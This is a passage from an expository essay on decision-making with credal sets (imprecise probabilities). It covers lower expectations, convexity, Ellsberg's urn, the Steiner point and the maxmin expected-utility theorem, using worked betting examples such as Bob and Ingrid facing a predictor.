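The agent can also use K to calculate lower and upper expectations. A one-unit bet that bit 7 is 0 has a lower expectation of 1, while a bet on bit 8 has a lower expectation of −1 whichever side the agent takes. The number of zeros in the first thousand bits has a lower expectation of 500 and an upper expectation of 1000. For any computable payoff that depends only on the first n bits, the agent can find the lower expectation by setting the odd bits to 0, trying every combination of even bits and taking the worst result. There are about 2^(n/2) combinations, so this may be far too slow for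 a complicated payoff. If the payoff is a sum with one term per bit, the agent can add up the worst values that K allows for each term.

The set of all distributions is a credal set that always contains the true distribution, but under it the lower expectation of any payoff is the smallest possible payoff. A useful hypothesis has to contain the true distribution while excluding enough others to guarantee the agent a higher expected payoff.

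### Why a set and its lower expectations determine each other

A credal set determines the lower expectation of every payoff by definition. The reverse is also true, and *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) gives the formula for recovering the set:

K = {p : E_p(f) ≥ L(f) for every payoff f}.

Every member of K passes this test, because L(f) is the minimum over K. The case of three outcomes shows why every other distribution fails it. If q is a point of the triangle outside K, we can draw a straight line with K on one side and q on the other, because K has no dents and includes its boundary. We can then choose a payoff f whose expected value is the same for every distribution on the line and rises towards K. This f has a lower expected value under q than under any member of K, so E_q(f) < L(f).

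If q gives red a probability of 0.3 for the urn, a ticket that pays 1 on black has an expected value of 0.7 under q. This is below the ticket's lower expectation of 0.75, so q is not in the set.

The argument requires K to be convex and closed. If K had a dent and q lay inside it, no straight line could separate q from K. If part of the boundary were missing and q lay on the missing part, a line through q could touch K, but no line could leave a gap between q and K. With more than three outcomes, a hyperplane replaces the line. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) derives the general result, called the *lower envelope theorem*, from the Hahn–Banach theorem, or in the finite case from Minkowski's theorem on separating hyperplanes.

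The theorem also identifies which rules for assigning numbers to payoffs are lower expectations of some credal set. They are the ones that meet three conditions:

- L(f) is at least the smallest value of f.
- L(cf) = c·L(f) for every number c ≥ 0.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The last condition is an inequality because two payoffs may have different worst cases. When p(c) = 0.02, a ticket that pays 1 on a and a ticket that pays 1 on b each have a lower expectation of 0. Together they have a lower expectation of 0.98, because every distribution in the set gives a and b a total probability of 0.98.

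The two descriptions come from different traditions. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who introduced the term "credal set", represented a state of belief by a set of distributions. The statistician Peter Walley started from the prices an agent would accept, and his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* made coherent lower previsions ("prevision" is an older word for expectation) a standard foundation for the field. The lower envelope theorem connects the two. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on both but also uses sets whose members have an extra constant term, which matters for updating.

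### The case for including mixtures

The urn contains a whole number of red balls, so only 26 compositions are possible. The credal set nevertheless includes a probability of 0.005 for red, which is halfway between the probabilities for zero red balls and one. Is the agent entitled to add it?

One argument for convexity is that someone may have tossed a fair coin to choose between an urn with no red balls and an urn with one. Before the toss, the probability of drawing red is 0.005. An agent that regards both urns as possible, and knows nothing about how the urn was chosen, has no grounds for ruling this out.

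But once the coin has landed, the urn contains either no red balls or one, so the proportion of red balls is either 0 or 0.01. The value 0.005 belongs in the set if the members are opinions that the evidence permits, since someone who considers the two urns equally likely could reasonably hold it, but not if they are candidates for the actual proportion. Levi and Walley both distinguished an agent whose probabilities are indeterminate from one who thinks there is a correct probability but does not know it.

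The other argument is mathematical. The expected value of any payoff f under a mixture is the same mixture of its expected values:

E(f) under αp + (1 − α)q = α·E_p(f) + (1 − α)·E_q(f).

An average of two numbers is never below the smaller one, so adding mixtures of a set's members to the set leaves every lower expectation unchanged. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) states more generally that a set, its corners and its *convex hull* (the smallest convex set that contains it) all have the same lower and upper expectations. A maximin agent therefore values every option the same with 26 separate points as with the whole interval.

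### What mixing does to independence

The main objection to convexity is that mixing can destroy independence. Kyburg and Pittarelli's *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) points out that people often judge one thing to be irrelevant to another, that they can do so reliably, and that such judgements make calculations much easier. Suppose there are two coins and their tosses are independent. Either both coins land heads with probability 0.2, or both do with probability 0.8. An equal mixture of these two distributions has different properties:

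| Distribution | First coin heads | Both coins heads | Second heads, given first heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both coins 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Both coins 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Two independent fair coins | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Under the mixture, each coin lands heads with probability 1/2, but both land heads with probability 0.34 instead of 0.25. Seeing one coin land heads raises the probability that the other does from 0.5 to 0.68.

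This is reasonable if the agent does not know whether the coins have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, because a head on the first coin is then evidence for 0.8 and should affect the forecast for the second. The tosses are independent only for someone who knows the bias. The objection is stronger when independence is part of each opinion in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a group whose members all regard two events as unrelated but disagree about how probable they are. If one member gives both events a probability of 1/3 and another gives both 2/3, the average of their distributions gives the two events together a probability of 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would require. The average therefore treats the events as related, which nobody in the group believes.

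Convexity also makes it impossible to assume only that two coin tosses are independent. The independent distributions include the four that make one joint outcome certain, such as "both land heads". Every distribution over the two tosses is a mixture of those four, so a convex set that contains all the independent distributions also contains all the dependent ones.

The difficulty disappears if the agent knows the bias of one of the coins. If the coins are independent under two distributions that agree on the known bias, they are also independent under any mixture of the two. The hypothesis that a coin is fair and independent of everything else is therefore already convex. An intermediate case is an endless series of independent tosses of a single coin of unknown bias. Bruno de Finetti proved that the mixtures of these distributions are exactly the ones under which the order of the results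 doesn't affect their probability. Adding the mixtures to the hypothesis gives up independence, but the hypothesis still excludes every distribution under which the order matters.

People who work with convex sets have responded by redefining independence. *Strong independence* requires independence only at the corners of the set, so the set of mixtures of the two coin distributions qualifies even though the coins are dependent under the distributions in its interior. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) considers this reasonable when the set stands for a single unknown true distribution. Walley's definition instead refers to lower expectations. *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (2013) mentions a review that found five definitions, so an agent that uses credal sets has to choose one.

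### Choices that reveal the difference

Whether the added mixtures affect behaviour depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose it can bet one unit at even odds on the second of the two coins, and for a small fee it can see the first coin beforehand. The expected payoffs, before subtracting the fee, are:

| Plan | Both coins 0.2 | Both coins 0.8 | Equal mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on heads | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
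| Bet on tails | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| See the first coin and bet on the same side | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The decision rule *E-admissibility* permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. If the set contains only the two original distributions, this rule never permits paying to see the first coin. Adding the equal mixture to the set makes paying permissible. The maximin rule recommends paying with or without the mixture, because copying the first coin has a lower expectation of 0.36, while the other two plans each have −0.6. So a maximin agent treats the first coin as informative even when the set excludes the mixtures.

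In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane count it as an advantage of non-convex sets that they can make such information worthless. They also prove that this kind of rule distinguishes any two different sets of distributions. For each distribution p, they construct a finite choice problem in which the rule permits every option if and only if p is in the set. If p is the distribution for a fair coin, the options are a ticket that pays 1 on heads, a ticket that pays 1 on tails and a certain 0.5. The certain 0.5 is among the best options only if the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. The rule therefore permits it if the set contains every probability of heads from 0.2 to 0.8, but not if the set contains only 0.2 and 0.8. The maximin rule chooses the certain 0.5 under both sets, because each ticket has a lower expectation of 0.2.

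The difference doesn't show up either if we compare options two at a time and prefer one only when it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If f has a higher expected value than g under both p and q, it also does under every mixture of them. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, study a related notion of irrelevance in a theory that does not rely on such pairwise comparisons. They find that this notion has very strong consequences, which one might take as an argument for E-admissibility.

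Whether the set is closed can also matter. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example in which the probability of heads is above 0.4 and at most 0.75. A ticket that pays 1 on heads is better than a guaranteed 0.4 under every distribution in the set. But the greatest lower bound on the ticket's expected value is 0.4, so the maximin rule treats the two options as equally good.

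With infinite sequences, closure can remove every restriction a hypothesis imposes. Take the claim that the long-run share of heads is 1/2, and call two distributions close if they give nearly the same probabilities to every result of the first n tosses, for some large n. Any n tosses can be followed by alternating heads and tails, which makes the long-run share 1/2, so the claim doesn't restrict the first n tosses, however large n is. The smallest credal set that contains every distribution satisfying the claim contains all distributions. Closure does preserve a claim about every finite stage. For the coin whose blocks double in length, the share of heads is always between 1/3 and 5/7 from the second toss on, and the distributions with this property form a credal set, although the coin's share of heads never converges.

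Convexity is harmless for an agent that acts only on lower expectations. Suppose the agent knows only that two coins are independent. The set of independent distributions is not convex, but for each outcome of the two tosses it includes a distribution that makes that outcome certain. The lower expectation of any payoff is therefore already its worst value, so adding mixtures can't lower it, and knowing that the coins are independent doesn't help the agent. Convexity becomes a substantive assumption if the agent uses a rule such as E-admissibility, under which adding a mixture can permit a choice that none of the original distributions would recommend. It is also substantive if the set is supposed to record which distributions could be true.

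## Why averaging over a convex set fails

An agent with a credal set still has to act. The most familiar approach is to assign probabilities to the set's members and average over them. In an interview with Kosoy for the podcast AXRP, Filan (2021) asked how a convex set helps if a Bayesian can average over all the distributions in it. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about everything the set left open.

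### Weights on a set leave one distribution

*Second-order weights* are a probability distribution over the members of a credal set. Suppose the agent gives the members p₁, …, pₘ of a set K the weights w₁, …, wₘ, which add up to one. Its expected payoff from a bet f is then

Σᵢ wᵢ·E(f under pᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ·Σₓ pᵢ(x)·f(x) = Σₓ (Σᵢ wᵢ·pᵢ(x))·f(x) = E(f under p̄),

where p̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ·pᵢ is the weighted mean of the members. The only step is a change in the order of summation. Since K is convex, p̄ is itself a member of K. The equation holds for every payoff, so the agent makes exactly the choices of someone who believes p̄ and has never heard of K. If the weights cover infinitely many members, an integral replaces the sum, and the mean still belongs to K because K is closed.

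In the urn where at most 25 of the 100 balls are red, the chance of drawing red is between 0 and 0.25. The agent could spread its weights evenly over that range, put half on each end, or put everything on 0.125. In all three cases it values a ticket that pays 1 on red at 0.125, so it buys at any lower price and sells at any higher one. If it used the set without weights, it could decline to trade at any price between 0 and 0.25.

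Adding further layers of weights doesn't help. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) describes credal sets whose members are distributions over another credal set, and so on. A distribution at any level determines probabilities for the levels below it by integration, so an agent that is unsure of its weights and puts weights on them still ends up with one distribution.

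Second-order weights affect how an agent learns, but the mean distribution over all the observations already contains this information. If two coins share an unknown bias, a head on the first raises the probability of a head on the second, and the mean distribution over both tosses includes this dependence. After an observation e, Bayes' rule changes each weight to wᵢ·pᵢ(e)/p̄(e), and the mean of the updated members under these new weights is p̄ updated on e. *Do we need second-order probabilities?* (2008) gives a method for eliminating second-order probabilities for repeatable events without losing information, but still defends their use because two-level models are closer to how people think.

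The hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit is 0 leaves the even-numbered bits open. One way of weighting its members evenly gives a mean under which the even bits are independent tosses of a fair coin. An agent with this mean is certain that half the even bits will be 1 in the long run, and would bet on that at any odds, although the hypothesis doesn't imply it. Other weights can give different forecasts for the even bits, but all weights give some forecast, and if the even bits are too complex for the agent to compute, every forecast it can use is false.

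(The collapse to a mean requires the agent to average the expected payoffs as they are. Smooth ambiguity models avoid it by averaging a curved function of them.)

### Bob and the two questions

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the problem with a bet. Two yes-no questions each have the answer yes with probability 1/2, independently of each other. Omega knows both answers and is very good at predicting how a player would bet on either question. It asks the player one of them, and the player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. A right bet gains $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

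Bob, a Bayesian, knows the probabilities of the answers but not how Omega picks the question. His information fits a credal set of all distributions that give each of the four pairs of answers probability 1/4, whatever rule Omega uses to pick the question. Bob averages over this set. If his weights treat the questions and the answers symmetrically, the answer to the question he hears is yes with probability 1/2. He expects to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 per round, so he bets.

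Suppose he would bet yes on both questions, and Omega picks a question he gets wrong whenever there is one:

| True answers | Question Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes, yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes, no | the second | −$1 |
| no, yes | the first | −$1 |
| no, no | either | −$1 |

Bob is wrong three times out of four, so his expected payoff is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 per round. Any other fixed pair of bets does just as badly, because it is also right on both questions in only one of the four cases. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. The loss is not strictly guaranteed, since Bob can win several rounds in a row. But after 100 rounds his expected loss is $47.50, and his result would have to be more than five standard deviations above the average for him to break even.

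Different weights would not have saved him. Under any single distribution in the set, at least one of the two answers to the question asked has a probability of 1/2 or more, so a bet on that answer has an expected payoff of at least $0.05. This is true even of the distribution in the table. If Bob believed it, he would expect the answer to be no three times out of four, bet no, and expect to gain $0.575. Omega would predict this and pick questions with the answer yes instead. Refusing is never the best choice under any member of the set, and therefore never the best choice under a mean. (The maximin rule does refuse, because for each fixed pair of bets the set contains a distribution under which Bob loses.)

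### Which weights are uniform?

Bob chose symmetric weights because he had no reason to favour one rule for picking the question over another. But what counts as symmetric depends on how we describe the possibilities. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton discusses an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A goblet contains wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of wine to water is between 0.5 and 2. If every value in this range is equally likely, the probability that the ratio is below 1 is (1 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5) = 1/3, so there is probably more wine than water.

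The ratio of water to wine is also between 0.5 and 2. If every value of *that* ratio is equally likely, the probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3. Someone who is offered an even-odds bet that there is more water should refuse it on the first calculation and accept it on the second, though the goblet and the information are the same.

Using the logarithm of the ratio instead treats wine and water alike and makes the probability 1/2. Using the share of wine in the whole mixture, which lies between 1/3 and 2/3, does the same. The two methods give slightly different probabilities for other events. For example, the probability that the ratio of wine to water is below 1.5 is about 0.79 with the logarithm and exactly 0.80 with the share.

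The disagreement is much larger for the urn. Equal weights on each possible number of red balls, from 0 to 25, make the probability of drawing red 0.125. If we instead number the balls and give equal weight to every way of colouring them with at most 25 red, the probability is about 0.245. There are far more ways to choose 25 balls out of 100 than to choose 10, so nearly all the weight goes to urns with 23 to 25 red balls. An agent using the second weighting values the ticket on red at almost twice as much as an agent using the first, though both weightings are uniform. The credal set is the interval from 0 to 0.25 on either description.

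Norton also gives an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, so indifference between the three gives France a probability of 1/3. But if we describe the last two as the British Isles, France gets 1/2. Norton blames the assumption that support for a claim must always be a probability, not the principle of indifference, which for him only forbids arbitrary distinctions. He thinks that sets of probabilities only imitate a different logic, in which complete ignorance gives the same support to every claim that could be true or false.

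An agent who averages over a set of probabilities has to choose weights. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, observe that the axioms behind expected utility require an agent to have a probability distribution but don't determine which one. They imagine John, a 70-year-old smoker, who looks up his risk of heart disease over the next ten years and gets 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53% from five online calculators. With equal weights, his risk is 36%, at least nine percentage points from every estimate. He could justify other weights if he knew which calculator to trust, but then he would have little need to average. Gilboa and Marinacci consider it more rational for him to admit that he doesn't know the probability than to base an important decision on an arbitrary one.

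### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people make and that no average can reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. There are four possible bets, each with the same prize:

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning, over the set | Under a mean that treats blue and yellow alike |
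| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 2/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the colours. Preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. No distribution satisfies both, so no second-order weights can lead to these choices. Weights that favour yellow make bet I better than bet II, but they also make bet III better than bet IV. Ranking the bets by lower expectation allows both preferences. If the prize is 1, the lower expectations of bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which puts I above II and IV above III.

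This counts against averaging only if the choices are reasonable. They are common in experiments, although some studies find them rarer than people usually assume. The encyclopedia reports an argument by Steele that they can't come from an agent who has a precise probability and merely has trouble introspecting it, because no precise probability would justify them.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer an explanation that is more favourable to Bayesians. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet often has an advantage over you, so people may be suspicious of bets on the urn too. A model in which players have precise probabilities and suspect each other can produce Ellsberg's pattern. The suspicion is probably misplaced for an urn that someone filled before the experiment, though it would have been correct for Bob.

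### What a wrong probability costs

An expected payoff reflects how good or bad each outcome is, but not how much the agent could lose if its probabilities are wrong. Averaging over the credal set discards that information, which the set itself contains.

For some decisions, averaging does no harm. Suppose the agent has an interval of probabilities, uses the midpoint, and has only two options. The difference between their expected payoffs changes at a constant rate along the interval, so the option that is better at the midpoint also has the smaller maximum regret.

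Averaging may fail when the set is less symmetric. Suppose an urn holds red, green and blue balls in completely unknown proportions, and an agent's mean gives each colour probability 1/3. A bet wins 1 unit on red or green and loses 1.90 on blue. Its expected payoff under the mean is 2/3 − 1.90/3 ≈ 0.033, so the agent accepts. If all the balls are blue, the agent loses 1.90 on every draw, whereas by refusing it would have forgone at most 1 per draw, whatever the proportions.

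An agent that knew this bet was coming could have refused it by choosing weights that give blue a probability above 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345. But there are three such bets, one for each losing colour, and three probabilities above 0.345 would add up to more than one. So whatever mean the agent chooses in advance, it accepts at least one of the bets. The maximin rule avoids this by evaluating each option under the distribution where that option does worst. No single mean can do the same, even for the simpler urn. To match the lower expectations of a ticket on red and a ticket on black, it would have to give red a probability of 0 and black 0.75.

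### A centre that depends on the shape of the set

If one distribution has to stand for the whole set, there are better ways to choose it than to declare some weights uniform. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, use the *Steiner point*. With three outcomes, one can find it as follows:

1. Draw a random direction in the plane of the triangle of distributions, with every direction equally likely.
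2. Find the point of the set that lies furthest in that direction.
3. Average these points over all directions.

Each direction corresponds to a bet, and the furthest point in that direction is the distribution that gives the bet its highest expected payoff. The furthest point in the opposite direction gives the same bet its lowest expected payoff. Since opposite directions are equally likely, the Steiner point is also the average of the worst-case distributions over all directions.

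For a line segment, the Steiner point is the midpoint. For a polygon, it is an average of the corners, weighted in proportion to their outer angles (180° minus the inner angle). If the agent knows only that outcome a is at least as probable as outcome b, the set is half of the triangle, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and inner angles of 60°, 90° and 30°. The outer angles are 120°, 90° and 150°, so the weights are 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12, and the Steiner point is about (0.458, 0.125, 0.417).

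The centre of gravity of this set is (0.5, 0.167, 0.333). Unlike the Steiner point, it jumps when a set loses a dimension, though it might seem the more natural choice. If the short side of a long, thin triangle shrinks to nothing, the triangle's centre of gravity approaches a point two thirds of the way from the opposite corner to that side, but the centre of gravity of the remaining segment is its midpoint. The Steiner point approaches the midpoint, because the outer angles at the two ends of the short side together approach half of the total.

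Gajdos and colleagues derive their rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. One condition is that small changes in the information must not cause jumps in how the agent values an act. Another is that if two bodies of information are equally good for some act, they remain so after the agent mixes each with a third body of information in the same proportion. The centre of gravity also violates this condition. A third condition concerns symmetry and requires, among other things, that swapping the names of the outcomes makes no difference.

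These conditions still don't settle Keynes's example. Under complete ignorance, the Steiner point gives France 1/3 if there are three countries on the list and 1/2 if there are two. Gajdos and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. Their theory lets someone value a bet on black differently depending on whether the urn has two colours or five, in unknown proportions.

The Steiner point also depends only on the set and never on the decision, so an agent that used it alone would have all the problems of a mean. It would be indifferent within each pair of Ellsberg's bets, and in Bob's place it would bet. Gajdos and colleagues therefore do not replace the set with its centre. They shrink the set towards the centre, moving each member p to (1 − ε)·s + ε·p, where s is the Steiner point and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The agent then applies the maximin rule to the smaller set, and its value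 for an act f is

(1 − ε)·E(f under s) + ε·L(f),

where L(f) is the lower expectation over the original set. With ε = 0 this is expected utility at the centre, and with ε = 1 it is the worst case over the whole set.

For Ellsberg's urn, bets I to IV have values of 1/3, (1 − ε)/3, (2 − ε)/3 and 2/3, so any ε above zero gives the common pattern of choices. One can measure a person's ε by asking what known chance of winning they find as good as the bet on blue. Someone who answers 1/4 has an ε of 1/4. The value of Bob's bet is $0.05·(1 − ε) − $0.475·ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 2/21, or about 0.095. A fairly small amount of caution is therefore enough to make the agent decline the bet, at least when it considers only fixed bets.

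### Is averaging to blame for Bob's loss?

Learning from experience, which a Bayesian might expect to help Bob, doesn't save him if his hypotheses are the members of his credal set. He loses for a while by betting yes, concludes that Omega prefers questions whose answer is no, and starts betting no. Omega then picks questions whose answer is yes, and Bob goes on losing three rounds out of four, like a forecaster facing a contrary coin.

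Suppose instead that Bob gives a prior weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis "whatever I bet, I will be wrong three times out of four", and the rest to the hypothesis that the question is chosen fairly. Each loss multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each win halves them. Bob refuses to bet once the probability of the first hypothesis passes 2/21. If he loses three rounds for every one he wins, he stops after about 36 rounds, having lost about $17.

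So the reply works if Bob's class contains Omega's rule or a hypothesis that predicts his payoffs about as well. The second condition is much easier to meet and doesn't require realizability, but it isn't guaranteed either, and Bob can't reliably judge from his own confidence whether it holds. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, discusses a class of problems, found by Gordon Belot, that intuitively no method is likely to get right. Yet a Bayesian must start out with probability 1 that she will succeed at them. Weatherson argues that this objection to Bayesianism does not carry over neatly to agents with imprecise probabilities, and regards that as a reason to prefer imprecise probabilities.

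A second reply is that Bob's mistake lies in his causal assumptions. Gelb has him assume that his bet does not influence the true answer, which is correct. But his credal set also assumes that the choice of question does not depend on his bets, which is false. The mistake doesn't even require a predictor. If Bob had to hand in his answers to both questions before Omega chose one, his answers would affect the choice in a perfectly ordinary way. An agent with a single distribution that included this effect would calculate −$0.475 and refuse. So would a follower of *evidential decision theory*, who treats her own choice as evidence about what Omega has predicted, provided she knew Omega's rule. (Kosoy grants in the interview that this theory handles some problems with predictors, but says that it fails on others.)

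This criticism of the example seems right, whether or not the problem is realizable. Bob's loss does not show that averaging alone is at fault. But the reply lets Bob avoid the loss only if he knows how Omega responds to him. If he doesn't, he has to average over possible responses. Omega might be helpful and pick a question Bob gets right whenever there is one, for an expected gain of $0.575. If Bob considers a helpful Omega and a hostile one equally likely, his expected payoff is ($0.575 − $0.475)/2 = $0.05, so he still bets. To refuse, he must consider a hostile Omega more likely than a helpful one by a margin of more than 2/21. The argument for including Omega's responses does not justify that belief, though common sense about strangers who offer bets may well do so.

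### Does rationality require a single probability?

Some critics of imprecise probabilities hold that an agent must have one best guess, however poor its evidence. Elga (2010) argues for this in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* with two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows it will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that its opinion of H will not change in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga considers it irrational to refuse both.

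An agent with a single probability for H never refuses both bets. It accepts bet A if that probability is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. An agent whose probability for H is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 assigns bet A a lower expectation of −$5 and bet B one of −$7.50. If it applies the maximin rule to each bet separately, it refuses both and gives up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

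One could avoid this by always using the midpoint of the interval, here 0.45. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support that exact price. Elga rejects imprecise probabilities and Kosoy builds on them, but they agree that averaging means giving them up.

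The agent can also avoid the problem by choosing a policy for the whole sequence. "Accept both" has a lower expectation of $5, "refuse both" has 0, and accepting only one has −$5 or −$7.50, so an agent following the maximin rule accepts both. The three bets on the urn with red, green and blue balls work the same way. Together they win 0.10 whatever the colour, so an agent that expects all three should take them, even though it has reason to refuse any one alone. Chandler also replies to Elga by showing that at least one version of the imprecise theory, but not every version, satisfies a slightly weaker principle than Elga's, and he argues that Elga has not justified the stronger one.

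Elga's argument concerns whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other, not whether its forecasts are accurate. It therefore does not depend on realizability, but it does not guarantee that the single probability will be a good one. Elga also restricts the argument to bets where the agent regards the truth of the claim as independent of whether it accepts the bet. The argument therefore does not apply to Bob, because his chance of being right depends on how he would bet.

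Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, makes a separate objection: if it is arbitrary to choose 0.45 as one's probability, it is also arbitrary to choose 0.1 and 0.8 as the ends of an interval. She proposes combining precise probabilities with uncertainty about what one ought to believe. Her objection has force when the evidence is vague, as with the chance of rain or a heart attack, but less when the information fixes the boundaries, as with "at most 25 of the balls are red" or "every odd bit is 0". Her proposal leaves open how an agent should act on its uncertainty about what to believe. If the agent weights the candidate distributions and averages their expected payoffs, it is in effect using their weighted mean.

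## Choosing by the worst expected value in the set

Averaging reduces a credal set to one of its members. The *maximin rule* uses the whole set K and chooses the policy whose utility has the highest lower expectation. That lower expectation is the *maximin value*:

V = max over policies π of (min over p in K of the expected utility of π under p).

In the insurance example, an agent that knows only that p(c) = 0.02 expects −1 from insuring and −2 from declining, so it insures, and V is −1. If the environment responds to actions, K is a set of environments, and the agent computes the expected utility of each policy in each environment.

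### What the rule guarantees

If the true distribution is in K, the maximin policy's true expected utility is at least V, because V is the policy's smallest expected utility over K. If we know only that the true distribution is in K, we can't guarantee more than V for any policy, because every policy has an expected utility of V or less under some distribution in K. The maximin guarantee holds even if the agent can't describe the true distribution, as with the sequence whose even bits are uncomputable.

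The guarantee weakens only slightly if the true distribution is outside K but close to one of its members. Suppose the total variation distance between the true distribution and that member is ε, and the best and worst possible utilities differ by R. Any choice's expected utilities under the two distributions then differ by at most εR, so the agent's true expected utility is still at least V − εR.

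A rule that chose the highest *upper* expectation would have no such guarantee. If the truth is in K, the upper expectation is only a limit on how well the agent can expect to do. When a commenter asks whether the best case would serve as well, Kosoy gives this as her reason for reasoning from the worst case. She also mentions an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, virtually any guarantee one might want for a policy is equivalent to maximizing a lower expectation for some suitable hypothesis. Without a published proof, it is hard to judge how mild the assumptions are.

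### The preferences behind the rule

One can also ask what an agent's preferences must be like for it to follow the maximin rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, answer this with a theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in a journal in 1989. An *act* in their theory assigns to each possible state of the world a lottery with known probabilities. Mixing two acts half and half means that, in each state, a fair coin decides which of the two lotteries the agent gets. They consider six conditions:

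- *Weak order*: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- *Continuity*: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- *Monotonicity*: if f is at least as good as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- *Certainty-independence*: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with h to the same mixture of g with h, for every *constant* act h, one that gives the same lottery in all states.
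- *Uncertainty aversion*: if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- *Non-degeneracy*: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

The theorem states that an agent satisfies the first five conditions if and only if there are a utility function and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of distributions such that the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the distributions in C. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If the agent also satisfies non-degeneracy, C is unique too.

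Certainty-independence is the condition that departs from standard theory. It requires h to be a constant act, whereas the usual independence axiom allows h to be any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler illustrate the difference with two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the agent has no information about the proportions in urn B. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. Now let a coin decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B. This wins with probability 1/2 whatever urn B contains, just like a bet on urn A, so these people must prefer it to betting on either colour alone from urn B. The usual axiom rules out that preference because it implies that a mixture of two equally good acts is exactly as good as each of them. It takes no account of *hedging*, the combination of acts that do badly in different states. Mixing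 in a constant act adds the same amount in every state and so provides no hedge, which is why an agent that values hedging can still satisfy certainty-independence.

In outline, the proof recovers the three properties of lower expectations. Let L(f) be the utility of the constant act that the agent finds exactly as good as f. By monotonicity, L(f) is at least the worst utility f can give. Certainty-independence means that multiplying f by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does the same to L(f). If f and g are equally good, uncertainty aversion makes L(f + g) at least L(f) + L(g). If f is better, one can add a constant to g to make them equally good, apply the same reasoning and then subtract the constant. A separation argument like the one used to prove the lower envelope theorem then gives the set C.

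The theorem describes an agent whose preferences meet the conditions, but it does not show that an agent ought to be averse to uncertainty. If the uncertainty-aversion condition is reversed, so that mixtures are never better than the acts they combine, the agent maximizes the upper expectation over a set. C is whatever set accounts for the agent's choices, which need not be the set its evidence supports. Under Gajdos and colleagues' rule, for example, C is the set the evidence supports, shrunk towards its centre. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a reading in which C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. On this reading, their axioms support the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for cases where the experimenter has no prior distribution.

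### Ingrid and the two questions

Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* contrasts Bob, who averages and loses, with Ingrid, who faces the same bets and keeps the whole credal set. The set fixes the probabilities of the answers but allows any rule by which Omega might pick a question. For each question Ingrid can plan to bet yes, bet no or refuse, so she has nine plans:

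| Ingrid's plan | Worst rule for her | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on both questions (4 plans) | Omega picks a question she gets wrong whenever there is one | −$0.475 |
| Bet on one and refuse the other (4 plans) | Omega picks the question she bets on only when she gets it wrong | −$0.50 |
| Refuse both | any | $0 |

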